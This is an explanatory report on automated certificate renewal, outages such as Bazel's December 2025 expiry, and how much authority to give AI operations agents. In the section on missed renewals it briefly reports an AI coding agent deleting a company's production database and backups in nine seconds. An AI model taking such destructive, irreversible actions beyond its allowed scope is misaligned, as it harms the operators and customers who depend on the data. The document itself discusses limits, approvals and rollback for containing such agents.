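# Handing infrastructure operations to AI agents: lessons from certificate expiry outages

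## Certificates, configuration changes and AI operations agents

Keeping an internet service running takes a lot of routine work, such as renewing the certificates that prove its identity, changing settings on its machines, and watching for faults and repairing them. Operators have been moving this work from people to software for decades, first to scripts and schedulers and more recently to AI systems that investigate faults and sometimes fix them. Each handover raises the same question of what operators must have in place to detect and contain the software's failures.

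Certificate renewal is a good place to start because many operators automated it years ago, it involves few steps, and companies have published accounts of what went wrong.

### What a certificate proves and when it stops working

When a browser opens a secure connection to a website, the server presents a certificate, a signed file that ties the site's domain name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority (CA), an organisation whose signature browsers accept, issues the file. For the most common type of certificate, the CA has to verify only that the applicant controls the domain, not who the applicant is (Barnes, Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues, 2019, *Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME)*).

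Every certificate carries a start date and an end date. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008), the technical standard for certificates, includes both dates in the validity period and requires them to be given to the second. The end date exists mainly to limit damage. Someone who steals a server's private key can impersonate the site, and EFF, the digital rights group behind the renewal program Certbot, points out that a shorter certificate lifetime limits how long the thief can use the key. The nonprofit certificate authority Let's Encrypt has issued 90-day certificates since 2015. According to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, it chose a lifetime short enough to push operators towards automation but long enough for those who still renewed by hand, and it will reduce that lifetime to 45 days by 2028.

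A client checks expiry with a simple comparison. Mozilla's code, for example, returns an "expired" error if the current time is later than the certificate's end date. Engineers have disagreed about the final second, and Gable (2021), in *Treating timestamps as instants or intervals*, observed that five milliseconds into it some programs accept a certificate and others reject it. One full second after the end date, both kinds of program reject it. A browser then shows its user a warning, but a program that fetches data from a server usually has nobody to ask, so it stops with an error.

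Service does not degrade gradually before a certificate expires. *The dangers of SSL certificates*, a post on Surfing Complexity, a blog about software failures, complains that every request succeeds one minute and fails the next, and that an operator cannot make the date arrive earlier for a small test group. A reader replied that refusing the connection is still the safer failure, because a client that carried on without a valid certificate could accept tampered files. This seems right, since clients that tolerated old certificates would defeat the purpose of the end date. The hard stop therefore stays, and operators have to renew in time.

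### How automatic renewal works, step by step

Before automation, an administrator generated a certificate request, pasted it into the web page of a certificate authority (CA), proved control of the domain, then downloaded and installed the certificate. In informal tests by Barnes and colleagues, this often took between one and three hours. Their standard, ACME, replaces the web page with messages between a client on the operator's side and a server at the CA. *Let's Encrypt*, a paper by the founders of the CA of that name, describes it as the first browser-trusted CA designed for complete automation.

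A scheduler starts the client that renews a certificate. Let's Encrypt's *FAQ* recommends renewing a 90-day certificate every 60 days, which leaves 30 days of renewal slack, the time between the first scheduled attempt and the old certificate's expiry. If the scheduler has stopped, the client never runs, so it reports no error. A schedule can also go out of date. Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* warns that a client with a fixed 60-day interval will renew too late once certificates last 45 days.

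The client then sends the CA a request, called an order in ACME, that lists the domain names for the new certificate. The CA replies with a list of the proofs it requires. This step fails if the client software is broken or cannot reach the CA. A 2026 incident report in Mozilla's public bug tracker describes a build system that pulled in a new, incompatible version of a program that renewal depended on. Nobody noticed until 23 days after the certificates expired.

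The client must next prove that it controls the domain. The CA might ask it to place a particular file on the website, or a particular record in the domain name system (DNS), the directory that computers use to look up domain names. The CA then looks for the file or record from several points on the network, which makes the check harder for an attacker to fool, according to Let's Encrypt's *How It Works*. For many operators this is the hardest step to automate, because the established methods all need a client with live access to the web server or the DNS. That access breaks easily, for example when a password for the DNS provider expires or a colleague deletes a name that the certificate still covers. A trial renewal soon after the first one may not reveal the fault, because Let's Encrypt can reuse a successful proof for up to 30 days instead of repeating this step.

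Once the CA accepts the proof, the client submits a signing request containing the public key, and the CA issues the certificate. At this step the operator depends on the CA's systems. Let's Encrypt's *2025.07.21 Complete API outage* (2025) records nearly eight hours without full service after an upgrade to the servers that look up names for its internal systems. A client with 30 days left before its certificate expires can easily outlast such an outage if it keeps retrying, but not if it gives up after one attempt.

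ACME does not cover the next stage, installation. The last of the protocol's four steps is the download, so the CA's part is finished even if the new certificate never reaches the machine that needs it. CyberFOX's *SSL Certificate Automation Failure* describes an example from December 2025, when the company's automated import failed and an expired certificate stayed in use on one of its services for about half a day. Staff fixed the problem by hand within fifteen minutes of identifying it.

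Finally, the server has to load the new certificate. Many server programs read the file into memory when they start, so they keep using the old certificate until they reload. Alert24, a monitoring vendor with an interest in the matter, describes load balancers (machines that distribute traffic among servers) that keep presenting a stored copy of the old certificate while the renewal software reports success. Loading can also fail. DFINITY's *Post Mortem* describes a 28-minute outage of the gateways to its Internet Computer network, which it traces to a change in how an ACME component behaved. After an upgrade, the gateways could not load their certificates and accepted no connections, although the network behind them was working normally.

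### Configuration pushes, on-call work and postmortems

A configuration push changes the settings of running systems on many machines without sending new program code. It can look less risky than a software release but do just as much harm. In December 2025, Let's Encrypt staff changed a setting that controls how certain host machines detect a failed network link. They applied the change incorrectly, and only to some of the machines. As a result, nobody could obtain a certificate from either of Let's Encrypt's data centres for 45 minutes, according to its report *2025.12.16 ACME API Outage* (2025).

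In engineering, the blast radius of a failure or action is the share of users or systems it can harm. As that outage illustrates, the number of machines that receive a change is a poor measure of its blast radius, because a fault in a few machines takes down the whole system if everything else depends on them.

The person on call, or now possibly the agent, must act when an alert fires, including at night and on holidays. After a serious outage, the team usually writes a postmortem explaining what happened, why, and what it will repair. Bazel (2026), a Google team that maintains a tool for building software, published one after a certificate outage. It covers the impact, timeline, causes and planned repairs, and has a section on where the team got lucky. Much of what outsiders know about failed automation comes from documents like this. They are candid by the standards of corporate writing,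 but the companies choose which ones to publish.

### What an operations agent does

An operations agent is an AI system that investigates a running service through tools and may also change it. Older monitoring software analyses alerts too, but follows the same path for every incident. An agent picks its next step according to what the last one returned. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of the field, count a system as an agent if it has at least two of these properties:

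- an explicit operational goal;
- a lasting record of its investigation or hypotheses;
- repeated selection of observations or tools;
- a decision to stop, escalate or act that depends on new evidence.

One of their examples shows how the loop works. A shop releases a new version of its payment service that stores objects in memory without limit. Memory fills up, payments slow down, the checkout system retries them, and the retries add traffic that slows everything further. An alert fires because responses are taking too long.

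An agent on call would read the alert and query metrics (numerical measurements over time) and logs (the records that programs write as they run). Suppose it finds that memory use began to climb just after the release. It hypothesizes that the release caused the problem and looks for evidence to distinguish this from other explanations, such as a surge in customers. Then it calls a tool to restart the service or roll it back to the version before the change. A restart would lower response times for a while but leave the fault in place, whereas a rollback would remove it.

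The last part of the loop is checking the result. Zhao and colleagues consider an incident over only when response times and work queues are acceptable again, and a message that the command succeeded does not show this. The same gap appeared in certificate renewal, where the client can download a valid certificate that never reaches users.

A mistake at one step of the agent's loop carries into later steps. If the agent settles on one explanation too early, it may use its later queries only to find support for that explanation. Without a check before the tool call, the agent then makes a change based on the wrong diagnosis.

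### Four levels of authority

How much harm a mistaken diagnosis can do depends on what the agent may do with it. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, define each level of authority by three things: the tools with which the agent may read, the tools with which it may make changes, and the gates, such as approvals and policy checks, that it cannot bypass. Zhao and colleagues classify a system by the strongest thing it does without a new human decision. On either definition a more capable model does not by itself move an agent up a level. Four levels matter here:

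1. The agent advises. It works from what people supply, and they do everything else. One system in Zhao and colleagues' survey suggested causes and remedies for more than 40,000 incidents at Microsoft from each incident's title and summary alone.
2. The agent investigates read-only. It chooses its own queries but changes nothing. AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent* describes a product that starts work when an incident is detected, examines measurements, logs and recent changes, and proposes a plan. For clusters of machines running the Kubernetes management software, AWS gives the agent permission to view and no more.
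3. The agent acts with approval. In the review mode of Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, the agent might find an application short of memory, propose a restart, warn of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime and wait for an administrator to approve or deny it.
4. The agent acts alone within set limits. In autonomous mode the same Microsoft product restarts a slow application in a test environment and reports afterwards. Zhao and colleagues ask for more than a missing approval button at this level. They want pre-approved, reversible actions, a trial on a small part of the system, a check afterwards and a switch that stops the agent.

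In Microsoft's product, the mode determines whether the agent asks for approval before acting, and its permissions separately determine what it can access. Microsoft recommends review mode for production incidents, which affect real users, but lists autonomous mode as the default for incident response plans, so the settings are worth checking before anyone relies on them.

There is less published evidence for the higher levels of the scale. Of the 22 systems based on language models that Zhao and colleagues audited, fourteen advised, six investigated read-only, none acted with approval and two acted alone within limits. Neither of those two had been tested in a controlled comparison of outcomes in production. Bilal and colleagues examined 13 systems and found that none had been evaluated on the whole sequence of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback. Both counts cover published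 research, so they probably miss private trials inside companies. Vendors already offer the upper two levels, but buyers have little public evidence for judging them.

### Missed renewals and wrong commands

Users don't notice a missed certificate renewal until the old certificate expires, but a wrong command can do harm immediately. Bazel's renewals failed for about a month before the certificate expired and users complained. In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a car rental software company, in nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

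An expired certificate can cut off every user at once, so it can be as severe as a wrong command, but it gives much more warning. With 30 days of renewal slack, a daily check has about thirty chances to catch a missed renewal, and running the renewal then harms nobody. A wrong command that does its damage in nine seconds gives a person watching the screen almost no chance to step in. Before the agent issues any command, there have to be limits on what it can reach, a way to try the change on a small scale first, and a way to undo it.

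The right result is also much easier to specify for a certificate renewal than for an operations agent's work. Anyone can connect to the server from outside and check whether it presents a valid certificate. An agent often has to diagnose the problem before anyone can say what the right action is, and a command based on a wrong diagnosis may run without any error.

The lessons of certificate outages apply only partly to agents. They apply almost directly when an agent fails by omission, for instance by closing an alert that should have woken somebody. The lesson there is to have a check, independent of the automation, on what users receive. The lessons also apply to staffing. Surfing Complexity points out that people whose renewals are automated get no practice at renewing, and people whose incidents are handled by an agent will probably lack practice too. Certificate outages are much less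 useful for learning how to contain a fast, mistaken change. Configuration pushes are a closer precedent for that, because they also alter many running systems before anyone can react.

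## Choosing which operations work to hand over

Operators no longer have much choice about automating certificate renewal, because browser makers and certificate authorities have agreed to shorten certificate lifetimes so much that renewing by hand will soon be impractical for anyone with more than a few certificates. Operators have more choice about handing other work to an agent, and the decision depends on what the agent would add and how much damage its mistakes would do.

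### Why manual renewal is ending

The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate authorities (CAs) and browser makers, writes the rules for certificates that browsers accept. In April 2025 its members voted to cut the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 47 in three steps. *Ballot SC081v3* (CA/Browser Forum, 2025) lists 25 CAs in favour, none against and five abstaining. All four browser makers that voted (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) supported the change.

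An operator who renews at two thirds of a certificate's life replaces a 398-day certificate every 265 days and a 47-day certificate every 31 days. For 1,000 certificates, the yearly workload grows as follows:

| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime | Renewals a year |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | about 1,380 |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | about 2,740 |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | about 5,480 |
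| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | about 11,650 |

The last row comes to about 32 renewals a day, or 11,650 a year. At one hour each, the low end of the range Barnes and colleagues found for manual work, they would occupy six or seven people full time. A practised administrator is surely faster, but even ten minutes per certificate would take more than one person's working year.

The ballot also cuts how long a CA may reuse a proof of domain control, from 398 days to 10. With renewals a month apart, each one will need a new proof, so an operator who automates the certificate download but still answers the CA's checks by hand will gain little.

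The ballot's sponsors argued mainly that shorter lifetimes keep certificates accurate. A certificate records facts that were true on the day of issue, and the longer it lasts, the more likely it is that the domain has changed hands or that somebody else holds the key. A CA can revoke the certificate, declaring it invalid before its end date. But browsers have to look up revocations, those lookups are slow and often fail, and CAs do not always revoke on time. Expiry needs no lookup. Shorter lifetimes also limit the damage from certificates that CAs issue by mistake, and they let websites move to new cryptography faster if an algorithm turns out to be weak. The sponsors also expected better automation, but as a side benefit.

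Helme, who teaches courses on certificates and welcomed the ballot, quotes the reasons given by four of the five abstaining CAs. IdenTrust doubted the security benefit for certificates that also vouch for an organisation's identity. TWCA considered the last step, from 100 days to 47, too drastic. SECOM could not justify the extra burden of 47 days over 90, and Japan Registry Services was unsure that the timetable was realistic. Helme replies that manual renewal is already impractical at 90 days, so the last step makes no real difference. That is true for anyone who has automated everything, but less convincing for an operator with a few old devices that cannot run a renewal client, because the last step doubles the manual work on them.

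In a survey by DigiCert (2026), which sells certificate services, more than a third of organisations reported an outage from an expired certificate in the past year.

### Replacement at short notice

Operators can plan for expiry, but revocation can come with little notice. Under the Forum's rules, a CA must revoke some faulty certificates within 24 hours and others within five days, whatever their end dates. The ballot's sponsors infer that operators should be able to replace any certificate within a day, though they admit that practice has not always matched this. In 2026, at least three CAs had to revoke large numbers of certificates.

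In April, SSL.com learned that a vendor's component had checked domain control only from remote network locations, without the CA's own check. It revoked 1.7 million certificates within 24 hours. Wayne (2026), in *EJBCA*, a thread on Mozilla's security policy mailing list, called this a success for SSL.com's revocation plan. According to SSL.com's *Compliance Update* (2026), the fault affected only certificates it had issued through ACME, and customers could get replacements immediately with no extra steps. The 24-hour figure counts revocations, not the sites that had a new certificate installed in time.

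HARICA, a Greek CA that supplies academic networks across Europe, had two such incidents in July. Under its published policy, its server certificates would no longer carry permission to identify clients from 15 June. Google had postponed Chrome's deadline for this change, and HARICA had postponed the change itself, but nobody had updated the policy. HARICA (2026) counted 66,105 certificates that broke that policy. To get them replaced early, it used ARI, an ACME extension that lets a CA tell clients when to renew. On 20 July it revoked 63,525 of them in 17 minutes.

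While reviewing that incident, the Chrome team noticed a different mismatch between HARICA's policy and its certificates. This one affected about 235,000 certificates and had a deadline of 25 July. CESNET's *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026), a notice from the Czech academic network, warned administrators that they would have to renew even the certificates they had just replaced.

The work this caused depended on the client software. GWDG's *HARICA* (2026), a notice from a German research computing centre, told users that someone had to start the replacement manually if a client did not support ARI. For certificates outside ACME, HARICA issued replacements where it could and emailed instructions for retrieving them, but somebody still had to install the new certificates. Two days before the deadline, about 71% of the affected domain names had new certificates.

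In October, GoDaddy missed its five-day deadline for revoking certificates that did not match its published policy. A third party had pointed out the mismatch, which affected 404,607 certificates according to Mozilla Bugzilla's *GoDaddy* (2026). GoDaddy's follow-up report in Mozilla Bugzilla says it had revoked 170,566 of them (42%) by the deadline, and its staff were contacting customers by email, text message and telephone. On 22 October, some Gibraltar government websites were inaccessible or showing security warnings, and the government was installing replacement certificates, as GBC reported in *Government websites inaccessible following error by website security company* (2026).

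Automation probably explains much of the difference between SSL.com and GoDaddy, although their customers may differ in other ways. Let's Encrypt (2026) rehearses a mass revocation every year in its test environment and uses ACME Renewal Information (ARI) to tell clients to renew immediately. If an operator's client doesn't respond to ARI, someone has to notice the certificate authority's email and act on it within a day or so.

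### Fixed programs and agents

Routine certificate renewal doesn't need an AI agent. It follows the same steps every time and has one correct result, so a fixed program does it better. The program costs almost nothing to run, and an engineer can read its code to see what it will do. An agent that works out the steps afresh for each certificate has more chances to make a mistake. At 11,650 renewals a year, even an error rate of one in a thousand would mean about a dozen failures.

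HARICA's larger revocation also shows that improvising can do harm when a working program already handles the task. HARICA had told customers that it would replace their certificates, and ARI was meant to spread the load over several days. Many customers replaced their certificates by hand as soon as the first notice arrived, and some ACME clients forced immediate renewals. HARICA says this traffic peaked just as it was preparing the automatic replacement. Other customers' scripts requested certificates that HARICA was already replacing, which produced duplicates. HARICA's notice had "URGENT" in its subject line, and an agent reading it could easily have rushed to replace certificates too.

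An agent is more useful where the next step depends on the result of the last one. HARICA could not automatically replace about 1,500 of the 235,000 certificates, so its support staff handled those cases with the administrators one by one. Some domains had a DNS record that did not allow HARICA to issue their certificates. Others failed the check from several points on the network. In the earlier incident, some customers had submitted keys that were known to be compromised. An agent could read the error, look up the domain's records, compare them with recent changes and draft a correction for the domain's owner to approve. A fixed program can handle any of these causes once someone has written a rule for it, but it can't handle a cause that nobody anticipated.

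Finding forgotten certificates takes both an ordinary program and a language model. Public logs record nearly every certificate that browsers accept, so a program can list those for a company's domains and pick out the ones that no renewal client manages. A language model is well suited to working out which machine uses a certificate and who looks after that machine, because this can mean reading old tickets, configuration files and handover notes.

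Bilal and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour for network operations. The model interprets the request, gathers evidence and drafts a change, and separate software checks whether the draft is correct. They cite work on router configuration in which a model's output was unreliable without such checks.

Some work can start with an agent and later move to an ordinary program. HARICA reviewed 13 related incidents at nine CA owners over five years, in which certificates or practices had departed from the CA's own published policy. The Chrome team wanted automatic checks that compare the policy, the issuing system's settings and the certificates, and told HARICA that more training or human review would not be an acceptable answer. Writing those checks means translating a long policy document, which took Microsoft six and a half months longer than planned, according to HARICA's review.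 An agent could plausibly write a first draft of the checks for experts to correct, and a program would then run them on every certificate. Similarly, after an agent has diagnosed the same fault in failed renewals several times, an engineer can build the fix into the renewal program.

### Sorting actions by the harm they can do

An agent that has found the cause of a failure can usually propose a repair. Before deciding whether to let the agent carry it out, the operator needs to know whether the repair can be undone, how much it could affect if it goes wrong, and how soon anyone can tell whether it worked. The ratings below are rough and vary by system.

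| Action | Can the operator undo it? | Blast radius | Time to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the logs | Nothing to undo | Small, unless the search overloads the log store | Immediate |
| Obtain a certificate without installing it | Yes, by discarding it | Almost none | Seconds |
| Load it on one of several servers | Yes, while the old certificate is valid | Users of that server | Seconds, from outside |
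| Change a DNS record | Yes, but other systems may keep the wrong answer for hours | Everything that uses the name | Minutes to hours |
| Revoke a certificate | No | Every server that uses it | Uneven, because browsers find out at different times |
| Delete a database | Only from a separate backup | Everything that needs the data | Seconds, but too late |

Deciding whether to hand over a task means considering together how quickly a mistake would be noticed, how easily it could be undone, and how much of the service it would affect. Anyone can see within seconds that a database is gone, but no one can restore it without a backup. A DNS change is easy to reverse, but a mistake can keep harming users long after it is corrected. Loading a certificate is low-risk on one server of twenty and riskier on the only server.

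Bilal and colleagues class repairs as low-risk if they have well-tested rollback paths, and as high-risk if they alter what the system needs to work correctly or have long-lasting side effects. High-risk repairs include changing a database's structure, making broad policy changes and permanently editing configuration. The researchers say each organisation has to decide where to draw the line and build it into enforced policy, rather than only describing it in the agent's instructions. They consider it generally low-risk to move traffic away from a failed web server that stores no data, but changing which copy of a database accepts writes can lose records or put them out of order.

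This split is a sensible start, but some actions fit neither class. Restarting a small internal tool, for example, may have no lasting side effects, but the team may never have tested how to recover if the tool fails to come back. The cautious choice is to treat such an action as high-risk until someone has tested the recovery. A team can therefore move work into the low-risk class by rehearsing its rollback.

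For network changes, Bilal and colleagues also propose a risk score, a weighted sum of a change's blast radius, its distance from changes known to be safe, and the share of affected settings that no test covers. They would give the agent less freedom when test coverage is low. Each operator would have to calibrate the weights. The score should not be able to overrule a ban, and they say that a good score elsewhere cannot make up for a failed safety check.

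### When acting beats waiting

Sorting actions does not settle whether to take one during an outage, when delay also does harm. A simple calculation helps. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed repair is right. If it is right, it saves *B* minutes of outage compared with waiting for a person. If it is wrong, it does harm equal to *H* further minutes of outage. On average, acting gains *pB* and loses (1 − *p*)*H*, so it beats waiting when

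*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, or equivalently *p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*).

Suppose a correct repair saves 30 minutes. If a wrong one wastes 10 hours, the agent has to be right more than 600/630 of the time, or about 95%, to save time overall. If a wrong one wastes only 10 minutes, the agent has to be right more than 10/40 of the time, or 25%. An agent that is right 90% of the time would therefore lose time on the first kind of repair, even though one that is wrong more often than right could still save time on the second.

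The rule assumes that *p* is known, but it rarely is. An agent's stated confidence is a poor estimate of *p* unless someone has checked it against actual outcomes. It is better to estimate *p* from how often the same action has fixed the same kind of fault before.

*B* also depends on who else is available. If an engineer would fix the problem within five minutes, the agent can save at most five minutes, and the threshold for risking a 10-minute mistake rises from 25% to 67%. The agent can also investigate further instead of acting or waiting. Two more minutes of investigation may turn a 60% guess into a 95% diagnosis, and that is often the best use of the time.

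The rule's most serious omission is rare disasters. Suppose a wrong restart loses 10 minutes in 99 cases out of 100, and in the other corrupts data that takes 1,000 hours to rebuild. The average harm is then about 610 minutes, and the threshold rises from 25% to 95%. An operator who has seen only the 10-minute cases will set it far too low. Some harms, such as the permanent loss of customers' records, cannot sensibly be measured in minutes at all. The rule also covers only one decision at a time, but an agent that misreads one kind of alert may repeat the mistake wherever that alert fires.

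For these reasons it seems safer to exclude irreversible actions first, and to apply the break-even rule only to those that remain.

### Separating the proposal from the decision to run it

Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a system that works in roughly this order, described in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*. They argue that most automatic repair tools focus on which action to take and neglect whether to act at all. In one of their examples, restarting a database and clearing a cache (a store of temporary copies) both have a 70% chance of success. On scales from 0 to 1, the restart scores 0.70 for blast radius and 0.25 for reversibility, while clearing the cache scores 0.10 and 0.98. By the break-even rule, a 70% chance justifies an action that would save 30 minutes only if a mistake would lose less than 70 minutes. Clearing the cache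 probably meets that condition, but restarting the database may well not.

Their system receives a diagnosis and a list of candidate repairs from other software, then decides in four steps:

1. It scores each repair for blast radius, irreversibility and uncertainty. The blast radius estimate follows the connections between services, irreversibility comes from the record of past rollbacks, and uncertainty is the disagreement among five separately trained predictors.
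2. It rejects any repair that exceeds the limit on even one of these scores, however promising the repair is otherwise.
3. It ranks the remaining repairs, partly by how similar actions turned out in the eight most similar past incidents.
4. It runs the best one only if that looks more valuable than passing the incident to a person. Otherwise it escalates or waits for more evidence.

In one test, a network fault cut off a payment service. A standard runbook, a fixed list of repairs for each type of fault, called for a restart that could have corrupted payments in progress and spread the failure to six other services. The new system scored the restart at 0.59 for irreversibility, just over the limit of 0.55, and rejected it. It gradually closed the service's connections instead, and the incident was over in 52 seconds.

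Dai and colleagues tested the system on Train Ticket, a practice application with 41 services. They injected 11 kinds of fault, and the system could choose from 12 repairs, escalate, wait or do nothing. A false repair is an action that fails or makes matters worse.

| Method | Incidents resolved | False repairs | Passed to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed runbook | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Language model with no risk check | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% |
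| Dai and colleagues, fixed escalation threshold | 77.9% | 12.4% | 43.8% |
| Dai and colleagues, full system | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |

The authors emphasise a 39% drop in false repairs compared with the runbook. That comparison favours their system, because it passed more than a third of decisions to people while the runbook passed on none. Incidents that people resolved after escalation also count towards the system's success rate. The false repair rate appears to cover all decisions, including the escalated ones. If so, at least 17.6% of the actions the system took itself were false repairs, which is close to the runbook's 18.3%.

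Comparing systems at equal escalation rates gives better evidence. When Dai and colleagues adjusted several systems to escalate about 34% of decisions, theirs made false repairs in 11.4% and the others in 13.8% to 14.8%. Removing the risk check from the full system raised its false repair rate from 11.2% to 20.1%, but that version also escalated far less. Checking each kind of risk separately seems to help, but by less than the headline figure suggests.

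The system also exceeded its own limit on false repairs. The paper calls this limit a hard requirement and sets it at 10%, but the measured rate was 11.2%. With a limit of 5%, the rate was 7.8%, and the system passed nearly half of all decisions to people. The paper acknowledges that its method gives no formal guarantee. An operator who needs a firm limit would have to set the target well below it and check the result.

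The system escalates less as the on-call load rises, which is more questionable. At high load, it escalated 2.8% of decisions, compared with 7.2% under a fixed threshold. This saves people's attention, but on-call staff are often busiest during the worst outages, which are poor times to give an agent more freedom. The limits on blast radius and irreversibility still apply then, so an operator who adopts this design should make sure those limits are strict enough without human review.

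Dai and colleagues trained the system on the choices of a simulated operator and tested it on single faults with known causes, but real incidents are often messier. The fixed list of repairs is an even bigger limitation for operations agents, because the system can score only actions on that list. It cannot yet handle a repair with a variable setting, such as how many servers to add or which earlier version to restore. An agent that writes its own commands can produce one that nobody has scored, and there is no record of past rollbacks to help judge whether it can be undone.

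## Noticing when automation has stopped working

A fixed program can renew certificates more cheaply and predictably than an agent, but it can fail silently, meaning that it breaks and no alert fires before the fault harms users.

### The Bazel outage of 26 December 2025

People who build software with Bazel often have to download the Bazel program, an index of the libraries their project needs, or a library's source code from a site under the bazel.build domain. Automated build machines depend on these sites most, because they often have no copies stored locally. In February 2023, the Bazel team set up a single Google-managed certificate for all the sites it hosted on Google's cloud. It was valid for 90 days at a time, and Google's systems renewed it automatically for more than two years.

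Before each renewal, those systems checked that they could reach every domain on the certificate. If any domain failed the check, the certificate wasn't renewed for any of them. In October 2025 the team deleted the DNS record of a test site it no longer used, docs-staging.bazel.build, but left the name on the certificate. The deletion had no effect for almost four weeks because no renewal was due.

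| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October | The team removes the test site's DNS record |
| About 26 November | Automatic renewal starts and fails repeatedly, and nobody receives a notification |
| 26 December, 07:35 | The certificate expires and builds start to fail |
| 09:00 | A user reports the failure on Slack, and a minute later a report appears on GitHub |
| 12:15 | A team member in Munich, who is out of office, sees the GitHub report and tells the team's chat group |
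| 15:08 | A team member in New York starts to investigate |
| 20:31 | A new certificate reaches all the servers and service returns |

The outage lasted almost 13 hours. No user reported it for the first hour and a half, and another six hours passed before anyone began work on it. It was a public holiday in Munich and the middle of the night in New York.

The repair then took more than five hours. The colleague who knew the system best was unavailable. The team's emergency instructions described a way of installing a certificate by hand that no longer worked, and they required a permission that only certain people, all on vacation, could grant. Google's cloud did not show why a new certificate had failed to start working, so the team had to work through a list of possible causes. A new certificate could take up to 45 minutes to spread to the servers, and one that showed as failed might still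 recover half an hour later, so the team could not tell how long to wait before trying something else. The last obstacle was that the certificate had to be attached separately for IPv4 and IPv6, the old and new versions of internet addresses.

The holiday explains why the outage lasted so long but not why it happened. An alert on 26 November would have given the team a month, most of it ordinary working time, to take one name off a list. The team had planned such alerts after a similar outage, but nobody had set them up. That earlier outage was probably the 2022 failure mentioned in *December 2025 Bazel Central Registry Outage*, an account by EngFlow, a company that works with Bazel.

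The team could have caught the mistake even earlier, on 30 October, if a program had compared the DNS change with the names on the certificate. The team now requires a new certificate with a matching list of names whenever anyone adds or removes a domain.

### Renewed certificates that never reached users

Bazel's automation never obtained a new certificate. In other outages, the renewal succeeded but users still received the old certificate, so an alert for failed renewals would not have helped.

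Zendesk, which sells customer support software, had a certificate expiry outage on 22 September 2025. According to Zendesk's *Service Incident September 22 2025* (2025), the company had created a renewed certificate in an older system before 21 September, but it was never copied to the current system, which supplied the mail servers' certificates. Incoming email failed for some customers for almost nine hours. Engineers installed the new certificate, restarted the servers and confirmed that each one was using it. Running that last check automatically after the renewal would have revealed the problem before the old certificate expired.

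Similarly, the failed import at CyberFOX happened in the evening and the operations team found it only the next morning, so nobody knew about the outage for nearly all of its duration. CyberFOX promised to verify that each import succeeds and to alert staff at once if one fails.

Monitoring can fail silently too. In April 2021, a software company began routing its traffic through a content delivery network, a set of machines that pass web pages on to users. The change broke the company's certificate monitor without producing an error. A certificate then expired and took a test environment offline for 43 minutes. The monitor had probably seemed healthy to the company because it sent no alarms, just as it would if every certificate were valid.

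The Microsoft 365 outage that began on 31 August 2026 disrupted email and several other services for about three days. It may have been a certificate outage, but one error message is too little evidence to count it with these cases. An administrator passed on the message, which stated that an internal certificate had expired, and Born's Tech and Windows World's *EX1464935* (2026) reported the outage as a forgotten renewal on that basis. Microsoft's own notices, reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in Microsoft 365* (2026), give the preliminary cause as an issue in "a core authentication configuration" and do not mention a certificate. *Microsoft 365 outage disrupts Exchange Online mail flow* (2026), which the email software vendor Suped updated in November, also notes that Microsoft's public summary names no expired certificate. According to The Stack's *Microsoft 365 outages run into second day*,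 Microsoft also said that a misconfiguration might be keeping authentication components from reaching part of its infrastructure. If a renewed certificate was among those components, this was the same failure as Zendesk's on a much larger scale, but that is a guess.

### Does monitoring or redundancy solve the problem?

The day after the Bazel outage, the engineer Lorin Hochstein argued on the blog Surfing Complexity that certificates are a fundamentally dangerous technology, because they expire without gradual warning, they fail for every user at once, and automatic renewal leaves staff with no practice at renewing them by hand.

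Several readers disagreed with the complaint about warning. One pointed out that every common monitoring tool can report how many days a certificate has left, and another suggested warnings at ten and five days. This is a good answer because, unlike most faults in a computer system, expiry happens at an exact time known in advance. The end date is written in the certificate, and a program can read it every day. A check can even test the site as if today were two weeks from now.

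But a warning helps only if somebody acts on it. A third reader's certificate supplier sends reminder emails from 30 days before expiry, and the recipients typically ignore them until the last week. A fourth reader, who was promoting a monitoring app, asked two IT employees whether they knew their company's certificate was about to expire. Both replied that everything was automated, but the certificate expired.

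Another reader suggested that Bazel could have run several servers, each with its own name and certificate, so that users could switch to another if one failed. If the certificates also expired on different dates, the first expiry would affect only one server, and operators would see the kind of partial failure that Hochstein says never happens with certificate expiry. Bazel did have a separate site with copies of popular source code, but it used the same certificate as the other sites and failed at the same time. Users got some builds working again by fetching the files directly from GitHub.

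EngFlow recommends keeping further copies on separate infrastructure. It also points out that Bazel needs a fix before it will correctly try another download address after a certificate error. Without that fix, the extra copies are of little use. Redundancy makes it more important to check every server, because if switching works well, users may never notice the first expired certificate and the fault can stay hidden until the last good server fails.

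Neither reply deals with the lack of practice. Monitoring would have given Bazel's staff a month to learn how their certificates worked. That is much better than learning during an outage, but they would still have had to learn. A team can get some practice by occasionally replacing a certificate by hand on a test site while the experienced colleague is at work.

### Checking from the outside

An outcome check tests what users receive and does not rely on the automation that should provide it. For a certificate, a program on a separate network connects to the site as a browser would and examines the certificate that the server presents. It needs to confirm that:

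- the certificate covers the site's name;
- a certificate authority that users' software trusts has issued it;
- enough time remains before it expires;
- it is the newest certificate issued for that site.

Comparing the certificate a server presents with the newest one issued for it would catch failures like Zendesk's. A certificate with five days left is still valid, so it passes a simple validity test. But if the CA issued a replacement a week ago and the server is still presenting the old certificate, installation has probably failed. A monitoring program can find the newest certificate in the CA's account records or the public certificate logs.

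The program also has to connect to each server separately. If nineteen out of twenty servers have loaded the new certificate, a single connection has a 5% chance of reaching the faulty one. The program should test IPv4 and IPv6 addresses separately too, since one may work while the other doesn't.

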